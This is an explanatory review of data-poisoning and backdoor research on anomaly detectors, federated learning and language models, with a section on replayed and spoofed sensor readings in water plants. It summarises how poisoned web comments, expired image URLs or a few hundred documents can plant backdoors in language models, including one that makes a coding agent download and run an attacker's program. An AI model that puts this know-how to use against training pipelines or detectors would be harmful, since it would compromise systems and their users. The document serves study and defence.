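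Injection adds whole records to the training data. Suppose a detector averages the last 1,000 readings it accepted as normal and raises an alarm at any new reading more than 10 units from that average. A false reading just inside the limit moves the average by about 0.01. The limit moves with it, so the next false reading can be slightly further out. If the attacker supplies every new reading, about 700 readings move the average by 10 units, and the detector then accepts a value 20 units from the original average. Papernot and colleagues report a calculated version of this attack on a detector that retrains at regular intervals, and conclude that learning from live data often makes poisoning easier.

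### How much corruption a learner can withstand

Kearns and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every learning method. In the form that Papernot and colleagues give, a learner can guarantee an error rate of $\epsilon$ only if the corrupted share $\beta$ of the training data satisfies

$$\beta \le \frac{\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}$$

For an error rate of 10%, the largest tolerable share is $0.10/1.10 = 0.0909$, or about 9.1%.

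Suppose a learner trains on 1,000 honest records and 100 from an attacker. Among the honest records, 100 describe the same situation, such as a pump running at night, and are all labelled "normal". The attacker's records are exact copies of these 100, but labelled "attack". The learner now has equally many examples of each label for that situation and nothing to break the tie. If it chooses "attack", it will misjudge that situation every time, which is 10% of honest cases. To cause this, the attacker needed only 100 of the 1,100 training records, or 9.1%.

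The theorem assumes that the honest records are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and that the attacker can rewrite each record with probability $\beta$ and put anything in it. The learner has no trusted records to compare against. Readings taken moments apart in a water plant are not independent, and most attackers don't know which situation to copy, so the bound doesn't predict the damage from any particular attack. A corrupted share below 9.1% also doesn't make a model safe, because the theorem concerns average error, and hiding one rare event hardly changes the average.

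### Choosing the poison by calculation

An attacker who knows the learning method can treat poisoning as an optimisation problem with two levels. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write it as

$$\max_{D_p}\; W(D', \theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, \theta)$$

Here $D_{tr}$ is the genuine training data, $D_p$ the poison, $L$ the loss that training minimises, and $W$ the model's error on a separate clean dataset $D'$. The inner problem is ordinary training, which finds the weights $\theta^*$ that best fit the genuine and poisoned records together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison that makes those weights perform worst on $D'$.

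The attacker starts with some poisoned records, trains a model on data that includes them, and calculates how the error on clean data would change if one of them were altered slightly. This gradient is hard to calculate because a poisoned record affects the error only through the retrained weights. The attacker alters the record in the direction that raises the error most, retrains the model, and goes on to the next record, stopping when further changes no longer help. An attacker who lacks the real training data can run the same procedure on a similar dataset.

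Jagielski and colleagues poisoned data on loans, health care and house prices used to train linear regression models, which predict a number from a weighted sum of inputs. In one comparison, the poisoned model's mean squared error was 155.7 times that of the clean model. In a case study on warfarin, a blood thinner that doctors must dose carefully, the attack changed the predicted dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%. For a tenth of those patients, the change averaged 359%.

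They also designed a much faster attack that uses only general statistics of the data and needs little access to the model. The optimised attack was usually more effective, which is evidence against the view that crude data manipulation works best. The comparison is unusually fair because both attackers add records to the same training set, but it is old and used simple models. A training method that repeatedly drops the worst-fitting records reduced the error to within 1% of the clean model's.

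### Attack records in a water plant's archive

Ozbek and colleagues tested crude contamination on data from the SWaT water-treatment testbed. They trained eleven detectors on normal operation only. Most of the detectors used a cleaned dataset of 449,919 records from 44 sensors and actuators, with attacks in 12.14% of the records. The training data was corrupted in three ways. Random injection added randomly chosen attack records. Similarity-targeted injection added the attack records closest to the average normal record. Feature noise slightly altered genuine records. Using four contamination budgets from 1% to 10% and three random seeds, they completed 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones.

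The table gives each detector's F1-score on clean data and its largest loss under any of the twelve combinations of method and budget, averaged over the seeds.

| Detector | What determines the anomaly score | Clean F1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-based (ABOD) | Angles to 10 neighbouring records | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Local outlier factor | Density around 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
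| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reproducing 30 records in sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reproducing one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Cluster-based (CBLOF) | Distance to one of eight clusters, and its size | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Robust covariance (MCD) | Distance from a centre computed without outliers | 0.726 | 0.126 |
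| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | Error after reduction to the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram-based (HBOS) | Rarity of each sensor's value on its own | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits needed to isolate a record | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Random injection at 1%, the smallest amount, caused most of the damage. The LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that handles sequences, fell from 0.881 to about 0.440, and the angle-based detector fell from 0.874 to about 0.305. The nearest-neighbour detector dropped to about 0.335 and the local outlier factor to about 0.398. At their worst, the angle-based, nearest-neighbour and local outlier factor detectors scored between 0.20 and 0.22, no better than the 0.22 a detector would score by raising an alarm on every record.

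The plain autoencoder declined more gradually, reaching about 0.566 at 10% random injection. Injecting attack records that resembled normal operation often did less harm than injecting randomly chosen ones, at least when few were injected. An attack record can be close to the overall average yet far from the attacks the detector must later catch. Feature noise made little difference to any detector.

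Detectors that rely on neighbours fail because a few records can decide a score. The nearest-neighbour detector learned from a random sample of 50,000 records, of which about 500 would be attacks at a 1% budget. It scores a reading by its distance to the fifth-closest training record, so five training records from the same attack are enough to make the next reading from that attack look normal. The tens of thousands of genuine records don't affect the score because none is close enough to count. PCA finds the directions in which the whole dataset varies most, and 1% of the records can shift those only a little. Each tree in the isolation forest learns from 256 records, of which two or three would be attacks at this budget.

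The way Ozbek and colleagues split the data probably makes the attack look stronger than it would be in a plant. For all but the LSTM autoencoder, they assigned records to training and test sets at random, so readings from neighbouring moments of one attack could end up in both, making the injected records near-copies of the attacks in the test set. The LSTM autoencoder's injected records came from the whole attack period, including the half used to test it. A saboteur would need recordings of something very like the planned attack and a way to put them in the archive beforehand.

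In other respects the experiment favoured the detectors. Ozbek and colleagues set each alarm threshold with clean, labelled validation data, even after contaminating the training set. In a plant, whatever corrupted the training archive could corrupt the validation data too. They also used only one dataset, tuned some detectors far more than others, and did not test optimised poison. The lack of optimised poison matters most for PCA, because they cite earlier work by Rubinstein and colleagues in which poisoning distorted PCA-based detectors in particular. PCA's small loss in this experiment therefore shows resistance only to careless or crude contamination.

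The isolation forest's score did not drop under poisoning, but its clean score was the second lowest. PCA looks like the better compromise, since even its worst score, about 0.77, was higher than the isolation forest's clean score.

### Backdoors and the effect of clean data

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without editing the weights directly, by adding training examples that pair a trigger, such as a small white patch in the corner of an image, with the wrong answer. Testing the model on ordinary images doesn't reveal the backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger.

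Adding clean data to a poisoned training set can strengthen a backdoor, even though it dilutes the poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this in *Homeopathic Learning*. They further trained a small network that could already read handwritten digits, using 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they put the patch on those four digits, the network read 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the same poison, the figure rose to 60.5%. Without the patch, it was at most 0.3%. Adding the same number of clean images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure with the patch from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the effect depended on the type of clean data and not just the amount.

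Without clean images of the digits 0 to 4, every image of those digits has both the patch and the label 7, so the network can fit the data by linking the label to the digits instead of the patch. Clean images of the same digits rule this out, leaving the patch as the explanation for the label. The patch worked on the digits 0 to 4 with or without the clean images, but adding them extended the backdoor to digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

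The effect was stronger in a language model. Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, to answer in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. A copy trained on those lists alone never answered in German. A copy trained on those lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

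They explain this with a simple regression in which the expected strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples give $L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30)$, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises $L$ to 76%. The formula captures the general pattern, but it doesn't explain why one model learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data at all.

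A company that tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore find it harmless, then create the backdoor by merging the batch with good data. Clarke and colleagues showed this mainly by further training two small language models on poison they built themselves. They have not tested it in pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, which uses huge amounts of text from the web.

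### A few hundred documents in a language model

Developers usually train larger language models on more text, so an attacker who needed to poison a fixed percentage of it would have to write far more for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attackers need a fixed percentage by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

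The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later, shorter training that turns a general model into an assistant. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the model obeyed harmful requests that contained a trigger, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

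Models easily learn to produce gibberish, but more useful backdoors seem to need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the model issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. Larger models were more vulnerable. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text and the trigger was certain ordinary-looking file paths, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 13.1% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. With a rare string of characters as the trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts.

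The attack was far more effective when the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update, than when they showed the behaviour in sample conversations (92.7% versus 3.2%). The attacker knew nothing about the model's design or later training, so this is a data-level attack.

The constant-number result may also be specific to backdoors. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured how much poison worsened models' predictions of clean text, and found that the effect varied with the model's size and how far it was through training.

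### False facts and medical data

An attacker can also poison training data with false statements that need no trigger. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight language models on false statements about capital cities, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, with 1,000 statements for each country. When asked to choose between the true and false capitals, the models chose the false one 95.8–100% of the time. Tian and Rizoiu then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cards. The false capital's share of picks rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with models trained on true statements. But accuracy fell by up to 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers often led to a third city. Counting how often a model repeats a false fact can therefore overstate how often that fact determines a decision, and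 miss other errors that the poisoning causes.

General tests may miss the poison. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false material about the spleen. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge that includes medicine, was only 0.2 points below that of a model trained on matching true material. Both models scored about 8 points lower than before the extra training, so the training itself caused nearly all of the measured drop.

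*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 studies and concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise medical AI, typically with success rates of at least 60%. In one scenario, an insider adds 250 images to a set of a million, and the resulting model misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. The paper estimates that a hospital would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice such an attack, partly because the errors would resemble known inequalities in care, and partly because privacy rules restrict comparisons between patients' records.

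These scenarios are projections, and Abtahi and colleagues describe no actual incident. The detection times are also estimates. Souly and colleagues poisoned only models that process text, so their results don't establish that 250 images would be enough to corrupt a scanner trained on a million.

### Getting write access

Write access to training data is often part of someone's job. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, records staff and research coordinators among those who could add false samples without access to the model's code. A participant in federated learning already controls its own training data. Security companies train detectors on reports of new threats from public platforms, and Jagielski and colleagues point out that attackers can submit reports there too.

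Outsiders can tamper with web data cheaply. Some image collections are just lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace the picture there before a developer downloads it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

Attackers can also poison a language model's training data by posting comments on web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many planted comments would reach the training data, using simulated comments to avoid vandalising real sites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying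 these rates implies that a planted comment would reach the training data from 0.13% of all crawled pages.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final data would have to try about 190,000, which is feasible with automated posting. But 190,000 is probably too low for the gibberish attack. Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents that averaged 1,680 tokens (words or parts of words), while the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words. Developers also increasingly use AI to rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from unnatural strings but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language.

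### What survives retraining

Reloading a clean model file undoes a bit flip in memory, but retraining from scratch on an archive that still contains poisoned records will train the same fault into the new model. A detector that learns only from recent data will eventually discard the poison, unless the attacker keeps supplying more.

Further training on clean data gives less predictable results. Souly and colleagues poisoned a model so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. At least 1,700 more training steps on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, even though every version had worked almost perfectly at first.

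Hu and colleagues' backdoor barely changed during the later training stages that turn a language model into an assistant. In the largest model, the success rate with the file-path trigger was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after practice on computer tasks. Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if at least one of 32 attempts worked, which favors the attacker.

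Graf and colleagues found much less persistence when they poisoned models to favour one company over another. Training on example conversations left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters and less than 15% in one with 709 million. Larger models thus lost more of the poison's effect, whereas larger models in Hu and colleagues' experiments showed more of it. One possible reason is that a backdoor has little effect during clean training, when its trigger is absent, while a general preference can affect any answer about the companies. The experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

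Correcting a false fact in a poisoned model may not correct the decisions that depend on it. After Tian and Rizoiu trained their poisoned models on the true capitals, the models again answered direct questions correctly, but the decisions that depended on the capitals did not recover.

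## Poisoned data against poisoned updates in federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with its owners. A server sends the current model to the participants, which may be phones, hospitals or water plants. Each participant trains the model further on its own data and returns an update listing the changes to the weights. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts another round. Google uses federated learning to predict the next word on its Gboard keyboard, and WeBank uses it to assess credit risk.

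Because the server never sees the data, a participant can mislabel its records and then train as instructed, which is data poisoning, or ignore its records and send any update it likes, which is model poisoning. The two attacks are easier to compare here than in most other settings because the participant, the server and the task can be the same in both.

### What averaging does to one bad update

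Suppose 100 participants are training a model with a single weight, and the 99 honest ones each send an update of +1. The last participant has flipped its labels, so its training pushes the weight the other way and it sends −1. The average is $(99 - 1)/100 = 0.98$ instead of 1, so the attack has hardly any effect.

A participant that writes its own update can calculate what to send. For the average to be −1, the 100 updates must add up to −100, so the attacker sends $-100 - 99 = -199$. The model then moves as far in the wrong direction as it should have moved in the right one. Enlarging an update to overcome the averaging is called boosting.

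A norm limit prevents this by shrinking any update that is too large. The norm $\|u\|$ of an update $u$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm exceeds a limit $\tau$, the server multiplies the update by $\tau/\|u\|$, which reduces its size but keeps its direction. With a limit of 1, the update of −199 becomes −1 and the average returns to 0.98.

The two attacks still differ under this limit. In a model with millions of weights, a forged update can combine changes in any way, while poisoned data can produce only the changes that result from training on it. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function that returns the larger of two inputs. Its gradient with respect to either input is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but an attacker who forges the gradient can enter any number.

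Forging an update can take little calculation. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, describe attackers who send random noise or reverse the sign of their real update. Neither requires knowledge of the other participants. In the more careful Little Is Enough attack, the attacker estimates the average and spread of the honest updates for each weight, then sends values just far enough from the average to do harm without looking like outliers.

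Zhang and colleagues point out that most model-poisoning attacks are meant to ruin the whole model, while data-poisoning attacks are typically meant to cause particular errors. Success rates from separate papers therefore often measure different things, so experiments that give both attacks the same goal are more useful for comparing them.

### Making a shared model misread one image

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tested data poisoning in federated learning in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. Ten participants, with about 6,000 images each, trained a network to recognise clothing. One of them wanted the shared model to classify a particular image of a sandal as a sneaker. It added 1,000 copies of the image to its data, all labelled "sneaker", but the attack failed completely. Adding slight noise to the copies didn't help. In earlier work on ordinary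 training, where one developer holds all the data, about 50 poisoned examples had been enough.

The attacker then trained on the mislabelled sandal alone and multiplied the resulting update by ten to cancel the averaging. After the third round, the shared model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence and still classified other clothing well. Boosting an update trained on the mixed data would also have magnified everything learned from the attacker's other images, harming the model's general accuracy.

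A server could have detected the boosted update by testing it separately, since the update alone produced a model with low accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore made a stealthier version that alternated between training on the sandal and imitating honest updates. This version also worked against Krum, a rule that replaces the average with the single update closest to its neighbours. Krum selected the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds.

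When the server instead took the median value for each weight, the attack worked without any boosting. The model's confidence in the wrong answer was close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. This complicates the comparison, because the unboosted update came only from training on one mislabelled image. A participant that deleted its genuine images and kept only that one could probably have produced something similar without forging anything. Averaging can therefore neutralise diluted poison, as it did with the 1,000 copies, but poisoned data may not always fail.

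### Thousands of participants and very few attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy in systems with thousands of participants, such as phones, where the server picks only a few for each training round. They argue that an attacker could realistically poison the data of up to 0.1% of participants but forge the updates of only 0.01%, because forging requires breaking into the device and altering its software. These limits come from surveys and discussions with specialists, not from counts of compromised devices.

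They tested both attacks on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and shopping records (Purchase). The server used plain averaging. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of participants | Poisoned updates, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
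| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Poisoned updates reduced accuracy by 2.5 to 90 times as many percentage points as poisoned data did, with a tenth as many attackers. But the paper's results section reverses the order for FEMNIST, giving a loss of about 2 points for poisoned updates and about 5 for poisoned data, so it's unclear from FEMNIST which attack was stronger. For the other two datasets, the results section describes the losses only as very low.

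Each data attacker could train on 20,000 mislabelled examples for FEMNIST and Purchase, or 50,000 for CIFAR10, while an honest participant had an average of about 20 examples for FEMNIST and 50 for CIFAR10. In one version, attackers used a substitute model to choose the false labels, and the attack did less damage when the substitute's design differed from the real model's.

However, the scoring probably understates the harm from poisoned updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy each model reached during training. Without a norm limit, an attacker can multiply an update by a number as large as $10^{20}$, which destroys the model the first time the server picks that participant. In the FEMNIST test, the server picked 50 participants in each of 500 rounds, so with 0.01% of them compromised it would pick an attacker 2.5 times on average. The recorded accuracy may therefore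 often date from before the model was destroyed, which is of little use to an operator who kept only the latest version.

The percentages are also hard to interpret in the smaller tests. The CIFAR10 test had 1,000 participants, so 0.01% would be a tenth of a participant. The figure presumably represents how often the server picks an attacker.

Simple defences removed most of the effect. With a norm limit, neither attack reduced accuracy by more than about one point in most settings, even when 1% of participants were compromised. When there was no attack, the limit left CIFAR10 accuracy unchanged at 86.6%, whereas Krum reduced it to 46.9%. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of participants forging updates, accuracy under the norm limit fell by less than 5 points. Limiting the number of examples each participant can train on was enough to stop poisoned data. When that limit was 100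 times the honest average, the loss of accuracy on FEMNIST and CIFAR10 was negligible with up to 1% of participants compromised.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated a federation of 50 large organisations, such as banks or hospitals, in which some customers supplied poisoned data. Overall accuracy did not fall, even with plain averaging. They did not test forged updates in this setting because they considered it unlikely that anyone could take over a professionally run organisation bound by contract.

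That conclusion is less reassuring for a group of water plants. If five plants train a detector together, one compromised plant supplies a fifth of the updates. Overall accuracy can also hide the most important damage, as the F1-score did in the water-facility tests by Nijsse and colleagues.

### A proof that data can do the work of a forged update

The gap between the two attacks may come from the way participants choose their poisoned data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in some systems, suitable data can steer the shared model to any result that forged updates could achieve. They study personalised federated learning, in which each participant has its own model and there is also a shared one. In its simplest form, training minimises

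$$\sum_n L_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \|\rho - \theta_n\|^2$$

where $\theta_n$ is participant $n$'s own model, $D_n$ its data, $L_n$ the loss on that data, and $\rho$ the shared model. The second term pulls the shared model and the individual models towards each other, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull.

The proof converts forged updates into poisoned data in two steps. First, if the forged updates converge to a constant value, some fixed model would have almost exactly the same effect on the shared model, so the attacker can report that model in every round instead. Second, the attacker can obtain the fixed model by ordinary training on enough examples labelled with that model's answers.

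In the earlier example with one weight, suppose the 99 honest participants have enough data to keep their own models at +1. The shared model that minimises the second term is the average of all 100 models, so the attacker's model must be −199 to bring the average to −1. If the models are linear regressions, the attacker can train on records in which the answer is −199 times the input. These false answers are as extreme as the forged update was, but the attacker trains exactly as instructed.

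The theorem requires the loss to be convex in each participant's own model, so that training can't get stuck at a poor solution. The server must keep its learning rate, which sets the size of its steps, constant, and the forged updates must converge. Finally, a participant with enough honest data must be able to recover the model it wants, whatever fixed data the others supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet this last condition.

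Deep networks generally don't meet this condition, because many different sets of weights can compute the same function. The theory can still apply to a network's last layer if the earlier layers are fixed, but the attacker must be able to create inputs that those layers turn into the values the attack needs.

When the theorem's conditions hold, poisoned data can do as much as poisoned updates, but the attacker may need conspicuous records or many of them. In linear regression, a single record can be enough. Its input must grow in proportion to the number of participants and its answer with the square of that number, so a basic check for outliers could find it. If the attacker uses inputs of ordinary size, the number of records needed grows with the square of the number of participants.

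Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested the attack on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. Ten honest participants had 6,000 images each. With 2,000 poisoned images, the attacker made the shared model classify 0 as 1, 1 as 2, and so on. Those images contained pixel values outside the valid range. An attack limited to valid values needed far more images.

A small change to the training formula gave good protection against forged updates in the same digit task. Using the distance between models in the second term, instead of the squared distance, puts a fixed limit on each participant's influence on the shared model, however extreme the participant's own model is. This has much the same effect as a norm limit. In the example with one weight, the shared model becomes the median, which is +1.

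The attacker in these tests worked out what to submit by watching how the shared model changed between rounds. This is a model-level attack carried out through data, by the definitions used here. The theorem shows that access to the data can be enough to match a forged update, but it does not show that crude falsification can match one.

### Imitating forged updates in neural networks

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tried to get the same effect in neural networks, most of which the theorem does not cover. Their attacker first calculates a harmful gradient, then adjusts a set of images so that training on them produces a gradient as close to it as possible. An exact match may not exist, because a small colour photograph has 3,072 values to adjust, far fewer than the weights in a typical network.

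The results depended heavily on how the server applied the gradients. With ordinary gradient descent and plain averaging, filling 1% of each batch with images based on the Little Is Enough attack caused three of four training runs to collapse. Images based on two other attacks slowed training only slightly, although the forged gradients they imitated had reduced the model to random guessing.

With Adam, a common training method that rescales each step, poisoned images imitated forged gradients much more weakly. Forged gradients at 1% reduced the best accuracy from 67.1% to about 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. Poisoned images at 1% reduced it only to about 66.3%, less than 2% of the damage the forged gradients did. At 20% of each batch, the images reduced it to between 61.2% and 62.5%, roughly a tenth of that damage. The model also reached its best accuracy later, between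 the 17th and 34th passes through the data instead of on the fourth.

The attacker in this experiment sees the current weights and supplies new poison at every training step. This is more plausible for a federated participant than for someone tampering with an archive, because the participant receives the current model in each round. But someone who can only feed false data to a phone, without access to its software, doesn't see the model.

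El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, restricted the attacker further, to changing the labels of existing examples. The attacker wants the poisoned gradient to point away from the honest one, $\Delta$. In a linear classifier trained on a batch of $N$ examples, changing the label of example $x$ from $y$ to $c$ changes the dot product of the two gradients by

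$$-\frac{1}{N}\,\langle \Delta_c - \Delta_y,\; x\rangle$$

where $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_y$ are the parts of the honest gradient that belong to the two classes. The attacker calculates this for every example it controls and flips the labels that lower the dot product most. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that no other choice of flips lowers it further in a single round of plain averaging.

They then tested the method on small neural networks with two servers designed to resist poisoning. One took the median for each weight, and the other took a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest 10% of values before averaging. The method did nearly as much damage as the Little Is Enough attack, and randomly flipping labels consistently did less. With plain averaging, the gradients from the flipped labels were at most 2.8% larger than honest ones, so a norm limit would hardly have affected them.

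This closes much of the gap, but only where the server already limits forged updates. With plain averaging and no norm limit, a forged update can still be as large as the attacker likes. The way budgets are counted also favours the label attack. An attacker who controls 20% of the data and flips half of its labels is counted as using a 10% budget and is compared with a forger who controls 10% of the participants. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found that, for the same number of flips, an attacker often did more damage with a larger pool of examples to choose from.

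Replacing the average can also make the result worse when participants have very different data. Peng, Li and colleagues proved in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) that if the data differ enough and attackers can only change labels, no rule can improve on plain averaging by more than a constant factor. Suppose seven honest participants send 0, two send 9, and one with flipped labels sends −1. The honest average is 2. Plain averaging gives 1.7, while the median is 0 because the two honest participants with unusual data don't affect it.

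### Size or numbers

With a norm limit, the number of participants that an attacker controls matters more than the size of any one update. Suppose there are 10,000 participants and the honest ones send +1. Within the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, an attacker could poison the data of ten participants or forge the update of one. Without a norm limit, one forged update of −19,999 brings the average to −1. With a limit of 1, the forged update lowers the average only to 0.9998, while ten participants whose flipped labels make them send −1 lower it to 0.998. Poisoning the data then lowers the average ten times as much, although both effects are small.

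Recent papers disagree about which attack is the greater threat. *PoiCGAN* (2026) argues that model poisoning is far less practical than data poisoning because it takes more resources, requires more control over the participant's system and is easier for the server to detect. Its point about access is reasonable, but the paper also promotes its own data-poisoning method. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, describes label flipping as simple and effective but also cites evidence that averaging can dilute it until it has very little effect.

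Much of the disagreement is about how many participants an attacker can control. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can keep out large numbers of fake accounts. Farhadkhani and colleagues worry more about online platforms, where anyone can open an account and supply data, and note that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. If fake accounts made up 30% of the participants in the example, flipped labels alone would cut the average from 1 to 0.4, and a norm limit of 1 would not change any of the fake accounts' updates.

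## Falsified sensor readings in water and industrial plants

An attacker who can falsify a plant's live readings does not need to tamper with its training data. The false readings may cause damage by misleading a controller, or they may hide damage that the attacker causes by other means. In an example that Mustafa and colleagues give from the SWaT water-treatment plant, an attacker raises the reported level of a tank above its true level, and the controller keeps the pump running until the tank is empty, which can burn out the pump. Hiding damage is harder, because a detector may compare each reading with all the others.

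### Detecting readings that don't fit together

A large plant has several controllers, each connected to the sensors, pumps and valves of one part of the process. The controllers report their readings to SCADA, which combines them into one row of numbers for each moment. The detector receives the latest row, often with a few earlier ones, and an autoencoder trained on normal operation tries to reproduce it. If $d_i$ is the difference between reading $i$ and its reproduction, the reconstruction error of a row with $n$ readings is

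$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2$$

The detector that Erba and colleagues attacked raises an alarm when this error, averaged over a short period, exceeds the threshold. Averaging reduces false alarms from single odd readings.

The autoencoder learns which readings usually go together, so a reading that is normal by itself can raise an alarm if it doesn't match the rest of the row.

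### Replaying old readings

A replay attack avoids this problem by sending the detector a combination of readings that really did occur. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) describes three steps. The attacker records the plant's readings, plays them back in place of the current ones, and sends harmful commands to the plant during the playback. Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026), in *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, write the false reading of sensor $i$ at time $k$ as

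$$\tilde{y}_i[k] = y_i\left[\kappa_0 + (k - k_a) \bmod T\right]$$

where $k_a$ is the time at which the attack starts, $\kappa_0$ the start of the recording and $T$ its length. With a day's recording, the detector receives the first recorded reading when the attack begins and the reading from 90 minutes into the recording 90 minutes later. After 24 hours the recording starts again.

An attacker who replays old sensor readings doesn't need to know how the plant or the detector works, but the plant's normal operation has to repeat itself. *DynaMark* (2025) analyses an attacker who controls all the sensors and commands of a machine tool and replays a recording made under the same operating conditions. The detector's errors during the replay are statistically indistinguishable from its errors in normal operation, so no threshold on them can reveal the attack. To detect it, the operator would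 have to add something that an old recording can't contain, such as small random changes to the commands, and check that the readings respond.

Stuxnet, malware that attacked nuclear centrifuges, is the best-known case of spoofed readings. Erba and colleagues write that it slowed the centrifuges and sent false sensor readings to the monitoring system to avoid detection. Anand and colleagues cite it as a real replay attack. The change of speed caused the damage, and the false readings only hid it. Stuxnet is evidence that attackers use false readings to hide an attack, but neither account mentions a machine-learning detector, so experiments are needed to test how well the method works against a trained model.

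### Controlling every sensor

Erba and colleagues compared replay with two cleverer attacks on data from two water-distribution systems. BATADAL is a simulated network with 43 sensors, read every 15 minutes. Its data covers a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. The WADI data comes from 82 sensors on a real testbed, read every second, and covers 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks. On both datasets, the detector raised false alarms on about 1% of normal readings.

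The replay attack replaced the readings with those from the same hour on an earlier day. A 50-hour attack, for example, used readings from 72 hours before.

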